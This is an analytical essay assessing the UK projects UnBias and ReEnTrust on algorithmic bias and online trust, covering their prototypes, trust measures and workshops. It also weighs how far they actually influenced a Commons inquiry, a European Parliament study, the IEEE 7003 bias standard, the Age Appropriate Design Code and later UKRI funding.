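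In an invented example, a booking site can put one of three hotels at the top of the page. The user would score them 9, 7 and 3 out of 10, preferring the first because it is cheap and close to the station. The site would score them 2, 6 and 9, preferring the third because it pays the most commission. A mediator would probably suggest the second hotel, which has the highest combined score and is acceptable to both sides. But the user would then be accepting a worse hotel so that the site can earn more. Whether that is fair depends on whether the site was entitled to consider its commission at all, which can't be settled by finding a compromise.

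The mediation also needs a platform willing to take part, and neither description of the tool names one that had agreed to. Without a real platform, researchers have to invent the platform's side of the argument, and they may well make it more reasonable than a real platform's would be.

ReEnTrust's policy brief mentions surveys and "sandbox" experiments (trials in a closed test environment) that compared different algorithms and used the mediation tool, but it gives no results. The workshop announcement and the Edinburgh abstract came too early to include any. These public accounts show that the prototypes existed and that the team meant to test them, but not whether either prototype helped users understand an algorithm, reach a compromise or trust a platform more.

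### The trust index and the workshops

The "trust index" that the team promised and later published seems to measure users' trust rather than rate platforms. *Peeling back the surface*, by Horizon Digital Economy Research, describes the Trust Index as "a measure of online trust" and credits it to Dowthwaite and colleagues, whose 2020 conference paper is titled *Developing A Measure of Online Wellbeing and User Trust*.

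The promised index was supposed to help users decide whether they should trust a platform, whereas a measure of users' trust shows how they already feel about it. The two could easily differ, since a platform with a friendly design and a bad record on privacy might score well on the measure of trust and poorly on the index. Researchers still need a measure of trust to tell whether an intervention has had any effect. But users who consulted it to choose a platform would mostly learn what other users thought, and those users may not have been any better informed.

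The Nottingham team also ran workshops with people aged 16 to 25 and people over 65 about what affects their trust online. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *ReEnTrust Research Update* describes three-hour sessions, but it was published while they were still under way and does not give the number of participants. The policy brief cautiously concludes that younger and older people "may have different trust needs" and that no single solution will suit everyone. It also recommends matching the style of an explanation to its audience. Both points are sensible, but the brief does not report how the two groups differed or by how much. The workshops also left out people aged 26 to 65, who make up most of the adult population.

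Horizon Digital Economy Research presents *A call to action*, a paper by Portillo and colleagues in the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, as ReEnTrust work on the practical and emotional experiences of 13- to 17-year-olds online. The paper is an account of the UnBias youth juries, so ReEnTrust contributed further analysis of existing discussions, with no new participants. That is a reasonable use of a second grant, but anyone counting the evidence from the two projects should count these teenagers only once.

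### Is more trust the right aim?

The most basic objection to ReEnTrust's goal is that users are right to distrust a platform that exploits them, and a tool that restores their trust makes them worse off. The policy brief is open to this objection because it makes a commercial case for trust. It argues that businesses must secure the public's trust in algorithms to benefit from their "marketing and economic potential", but a dishonest business would benefit from that trust at least as much as an honest one.

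The best part of the project's reply is the brief's recommendation of independent certification, because a certifier can check things that users can't see. But certification needs an agreed standard, and the fairness test that UnBias's stakeholders proposed has the same difficulty.

After the project ended, the Nottingham team wrote more directly that anyone trying to rebuild trust in algorithms must also ensure the algorithms are "actually trustworthy in the first place". The team also pointed to the project's use of responsible research and innovation. Consulting stakeholders makes it more likely that someone will object to a bad aim in time, but studying a platform responsibly doesn't ensure that the platform itself is trustworthy.

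The University of Oxford's *Peeling back the surface* (2022) announced ReEnTrust's animation, *Algorithms and Us*, on 26 January 2022. The film covers the harmful effects of algorithms and efforts to reduce them, and Jirotka hoped it would help people start questioning those effects. People who do may trust some platforms less, which would be a good result if those platforms deserve less trust.

In Jisc's *Algorithms* (2021), Andrew Cormack, the UK education technology body's chief regulatory adviser, wrote that the team had looked beyond the mathematics in its work on explanations. It had explored the benefits of telling people why an organisation chose to automate a task, how it makes money and where the data goes. Cormack argued that trust depends on shared interests. He is happy to rely on an organisation that suffers when its algorithm goes wrong, but if an organisation profits from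 things that make him uncomfortable, he demands detailed explanations or simply obstructs its data collection.

This idea is more useful than trust in general because it gives users a reason to treat platforms differently. But a platform normally writes its own explanation and can leave out the awkward parts. Cormack's comparison with computer security suggests a partial remedy. Organisations used to hide their security breaches, and he now trusts those that explain publicly what went wrong and what they have done about it.

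The objection also suggests how to test a tool like ReEnTrust's. Researchers could build two versions of a booking site, one that ranks hotels honestly and one that secretly favours those paying commission, and ask people to rate their trust in each from 1 to 7. The tool would succeed if it raised the average rating for the honest site and lowered it for the other. If it raised the average from 3 to 5 on both sites, it would have failed, because people would also trust the dishonest site more.

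## Did the projects influence policy and later funding for responsible AI?

The UnBias team certainly took part in policy-making, but its influence is much harder to show. The evidence is strongest for an engineering standard on bias, which a team member proposed and chaired, and weakest for the larger research programmes that came later.

Horizon's *Policy Impact* lists about 50 contributions to public policy between 2014 and 2025. Most are replies to inquiries and consultations. Anyone can submit these, so they show effort but not influence. The list also credits Horizon as a whole and doesn't mention UnBias or ReEnTrust. A better test of influence is whether officials did something they probably wouldn't have done without the projects.

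### The Commons inquiry on algorithms

In April 2017, the team sent evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was investigating algorithms in decision-making. UnBias (2017) also records a submission to a separate Commons inquiry on fake news.

The team wanted meaningful transparency, but Horizon Digital Economy Research argued that transparency alone would not solve the problem and that people also needed a way to challenge decisions they thought unfair. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in 2018, would let them do so only when an algorithm made a decision entirely by itself and the decision clearly had a significant impact on them. It would not cover a sentence passed by a judge who had read a computer's risk score, even if the score largely determined the sentence.

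The team suggested that a neutral body audit algorithms under a non-disclosure agreement to protect companies' secrets. Experts would examine the system and certify it without publishing the code or anyone's personal data. The team called this a recurring suggestion among researchers and referred MPs to Andrew Tutt's paper "An FDA for Algorithms", named after the American drugs regulator. It also passed on its stakeholders' suggestion of an ombudsman to settle disputes.

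A snap election interrupted the inquiry in June 2017. The new committee resumed it that September and published its report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, in May 2018. The report cites the team's evidence four times. Two of the citations are in the chapter on bias, for the points that complex systems have more stages at which errors can build up and that nobody sees an algorithm's code and training data together. The other two are in a paragraph on trade secrets, for the role of patents and for a warning against putting commercial interests above people's right to information about themselves.

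So the committee found the evidence useful for explaining the problem. Its recommendations also resemble what the team wanted, but the committee mostly credits other witnesses on these points:

| What the team wanted | What the committee recommended | Witnesses it cited on the point | The Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency that people can use | Publish explanations by default when algorithms affect people's rights and liberties | Many, including the UnBias team on trade secrets | Accepted that the civil service should be transparent, but did not commit to a list of its important algorithms |
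| A way to challenge decisions | A new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Information Commissioner should consider it | Oxford Internet Institute, University College London and others | No plans for a legal right |
| Confidential audit by experts | The Centre should immediately evaluate audits, certification and other tools | Google, the Alan Turing Institute and others | Did not agree to make this the Centre's first task |

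The Government's answers come from *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*, a Civil Service World report on the official response of September 2018.

University College London also used the team's favourite phrase, separately asking for research into "meaningful algorithmic transparency and accountability". The committee preferred a different solution to the confidentiality problem, in which "data trusts" would release information with the sensitive parts removed. It also worried about officials who rubber-stamp an algorithm's advice. The team had raised a similar problem, but the committee cited mathematicians and University College London instead.

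The committee would probably have made the same recommendations if the UnBias team had sent nothing. The team may have had more effect on the new Centre, since Koene co-wrote its July 2019 summary of research on bias in algorithmic decisions. The summary at least gave the Government's advisers an account of the subject from someone who had studied it for years.

### The European Parliament study

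Members of the European Parliament asked the team directly for help. UnBias' *Presentation of "a governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency"* (2018) dates the request to the start of that year, and the Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA (2019), says its chair, Eva Kaili, made it. Koene led the work, and the team presented a draft in October 2018.

The final text, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), has nine authors. Koene, Webb and Patel came from UnBias, while others worked at Purdue University and the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Its most detailed proposal is for public authorities to carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment" before they buy or use a system. A council that wanted software to decide who gets help at home, for example, would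 have to:

1. Publish its definition of an algorithmic system, so that residents could see which software it would assess.
2. Announce what the software was for and how the council intended to use it.
3. Check the software for errors, bias and harm, involve the people most affected, and publish a plan for reducing the harm.
4. Explain how outside researchers could go on examining the software once it was in use.
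5. Invite comments from the public, deal with the problems they raised and publish a final assessment.
6. Repeat the assessment regularly, and let the public challenge the council if it had failed to fix those problems.

The council would also have to require suppliers by contract to hand over the technical information it needed. This is a sensible use of public money, because many technology companies depend on government contracts and so would have a reason to build systems they could explain.

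For private companies, the study considers strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its system causes even if the company was not careless. Liability could vary with how transparent the system is and how critical its task. An opaque system that steers cars might carry much more liability than a transparent one that recommends films. The study also aimed to grade systems by their impact, so that regulators would examine the most dangerous ones most closely.

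Some of this clearly came from UnBias. The study cites the team's experiment on allocating coursework, argues that releasing source code often wouldn't give people meaningful transparency, and recommends teaching "algorithmic literacy", which the youth jurors had also recommended. The impact assessment probably came more from AI Now. Dillon Reisman, who co-wrote the study, had helped write the institute's own version, published in April 2018.

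Commissioning the study is good evidence that officials valued the team's expertise, but not that the Parliament acted on the advice. The study carries the usual disclaimer that its opinions are not the Parliament's. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates systems according to their risk, and it requires some public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. But the study found that much of the existing practice in regulating technology was already based on risk, so lawmakers could have taken the idea from many other sources.

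### The IEEE standard on bias

In April 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. In *Algorithmic bias*, Koene describes proposing a standard on bias as part of that initiative, with support from its executive director. IEEE numbered the project P7003. Koene was chairing its working group by April 2017, and Dowthwaite served as secretary.

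The team told the Commons committee that the standard would support certification. It would include benchmarking procedures, criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias, and guidelines for stating the limits of an algorithm's use. Anyone who used the algorithm outside those limits would lose the certification. For instance, a company with a hiring tool certified for graduate applications could not rely on that certificate when hiring warehouse staff.

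IEEE approved the standard on 11 December 2024 and published it on 24 January 2025 as IEEE 7003-2024. IEEE's summary (2025) keeps the criteria for choosing data and the guidelines on limits. It adds advice on preventing users from misreading a system's output, for example by mistaking correlation for causation. It doesn't mention benchmarking or certification, so the finished standard may be less demanding than the one the team described to MPs.

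The standard also develops the team's distinction between bias that a task requires and bias that it doesn't. In IEEE's announcement of the standard, its working group explains that users draw up a "Bias Profile" to make the best use of productive bias and reduce harmful bias. In IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, Koene distinguishes the two by testing whether a difference in outputs can be traced to a difference in inputs that matters to the task. If it can't, it is probably unwanted. This test is more precise than the definition the team gave Parliament, but it has the same weakness, because the company that owns an algorithm normally decides its task.

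The IEEE standard is the strongest case of influence, because Koene, a member of the UnBias team, proposed it, led the work and put forward the same distinction years before publication. But the standard can't be credited to UnBias alone. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* names IEEE's ethics initiative as the inspiration, not UnBias. Koene had also left Nottingham and was no longer chair by the time the standard came out. IEEE now lists Gerlinde Weger as chair.

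Koene said that the standard would "provide the required accountability" to show that developers had avoided harmful bias. That seems too optimistic for a voluntary document, which the companies with the most to hide can ignore. Horizon's announcement does not name any company that has adopted it. The work was also slow. Koene's April 2019 study for the European Parliament gave an estimate of one and a half to four years for the first international standards in this area, and this one took almost six.

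### The Age Appropriate Design Code

The University of Nottingham makes its boldest claim about the Age Appropriate Design Code, the UK Information Commissioner's statutory code on how online services that children are likely to use must handle children's data. Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Commissioner to write the code. In its case study for the national research assessment, the university claims that Horizon's findings were "instrumental in underpinning the amendment" that became section 123, and in turning that section into a working code.

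The university had a reason to describe the projects' influence generously, because these case studies help determine its funding. Its main source is Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign for the amendment and supplied a testimonial in August 2020. Kidron was well placed to know what helped the campaign, but she isn't independent, because 5Rights, the charity she founded, had worked with Horizon since 2014 and had Koene on its board of trustees.

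The quoted testimonial is also narrower than the university's claim. Kidron wrote that research from CaSMa and UnBias was "instrumental to the campaign", which succeeded. Research can be very useful to campaigners who would have demanded the same law without it. To show that the research changed the outcome, the university would need evidence that it persuaded some of the people who had to accept the amendment, such as ministers or undecided peers.

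The dates suggest that CaSMa, the earlier Nottingham project, deserves most of whatever credit is due:

- In October 2016, McAuley presented CaSMa's jury findings to a House of Lords committee on children and the internet.
- In January 2017, Kidron launched a report of those findings, *The Internet on Our Own Terms*, in Parliament.
- In March 2017, the Lords committee cited Horizon's research seven times and called for minimum standards and a commitment to child-centred design.
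- In late 2017, the Lords accepted Kidron's amendment. The case study puts this in November, but lists Kidron's speech on the amendment as dating from 11 December.
- In 2018, Horizon and 5Rights sent the Commissioner evidence for the Code from both projects' juries. Horizon dates it to June, the case study to September.

UnBias held its first youth juries in February 2017, too late to inform McAuley's evidence or the January report. The early juries could have helped the campaign later that year. The project had a better chance of influencing the Code's contents, because it had finished all its juries by June 2018.

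The clearest link between the research and the Code also comes from CaSMa. The case study identifies a 5Rights report, *Digital Childhood*, as one of six key documents behind the Code. Perez Vallejos contributed to that report, which refers to *The Internet on Our Own Terms* on three pages.

Some of the Code's 15 standards match what UnBias's jurors wanted. Services must explain their use of data in clear language suited to a child's age and normally switch profiling off by default. But the GDPR already required clear language, particularly for children, and campaigners had complained about profiling for years. The similarity makes the university's claim plausible, but it doesn't show that the juries influenced the Code.

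The Code came into force in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. The case study cites TikTok's removal of direct messaging for under-16s and Instagram's removal of its "following" tab as early signs of compliance, but it gives no evidence that either company acted because of the Code. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later added a related duty to data protection law itself, requiring services that children are likely to use to consider how best to protect them when designing their use of data.

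Horizon's research probably helped Kidron argue for the Code, but the evidence doesn't show that it was essential. The evidence that UnBias in particular helped is weak.

### Later research programmes

ReEnTrust is the most direct link between UnBias and later funding. The same three universities won a second grant from the same programme, and reviewers presumably counted the first project in their favour. In April 2018 the Government announced £11 million for research on the ethics and security of data sharing, which probably funded the call that paid for ReEnTrust. The Commons committee reported a month later, so its recommendations can't have prompted that spending.

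UKRI later funded two programmes, each with roughly 13 times the combined funding of UnBias and ReEnTrust. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme began in 2020 with £33 million to study how machines that act with little human control, such as driverless vehicles, could earn and deserve the public's trust. In 2023 UKRI put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, which was to bring researchers together with companies, policymakers and the public so that AI would benefit society. The University of Southampton led the central hub of the first programme and then the second, and Nottingham was a partner in both.

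The programmes shared people and methods with the earlier projects. Perez Vallejos worked on responsible research at the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems hub. Portillo helped make a deck of cards for the hub that prompts researchers to consider the effects of their work, much as UnBias's cards did for algorithms. Horizon and the hub also replied jointly to official consultations, including one in January 2021 on algorithms and competition and one in May 2023 on foundation models, the large models that underlie many AI products.

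This continuity shows that the earlier grants helped build a group of experienced researchers, which is a benefit. But researchers who have spent years on trust in algorithms will naturally apply when a funder offers money for trustworthy systems, whether or not their work influenced the funder. Better evidence of influence would be a planning document in which UKRI relied on the projects' findings, or an official's account of how they affected the design of a programme. Nottingham's case study doesn't claim any such influence, but the omission proves little because the national assessment defines impact as an effect beyond academia.

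The projects might have influenced UKRI indirectly through the Commons committee. In its conclusions, the committee called for UKRI to fund enough research on bias, accountability and transparency, and the Government agreed to work with UKRI to determine whether more was needed. But the UnBias team hadn't asked for new funding in its evidence. The committee instead cited the Royal Society, University College London, the think tank Future Advocacy and the trade body techUK. The Royal Society had urged funders to support research on the fairness, robustness and interpretability of machine learning, which is much closer to what UKRI later funded.

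UKRI also had more obvious reasons to fund the two programmes. The Government had announced an AI deal worth almost £1 billion. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal drew attention to the misuse of Facebook data. By the time Responsible AI UK began, ChatGPT had made AI a common subject of political debate. UKRI would very probably have funded both programmes even if UnBias and ReEnTrust had never existed, although it might have found fewer people ready to do the work.
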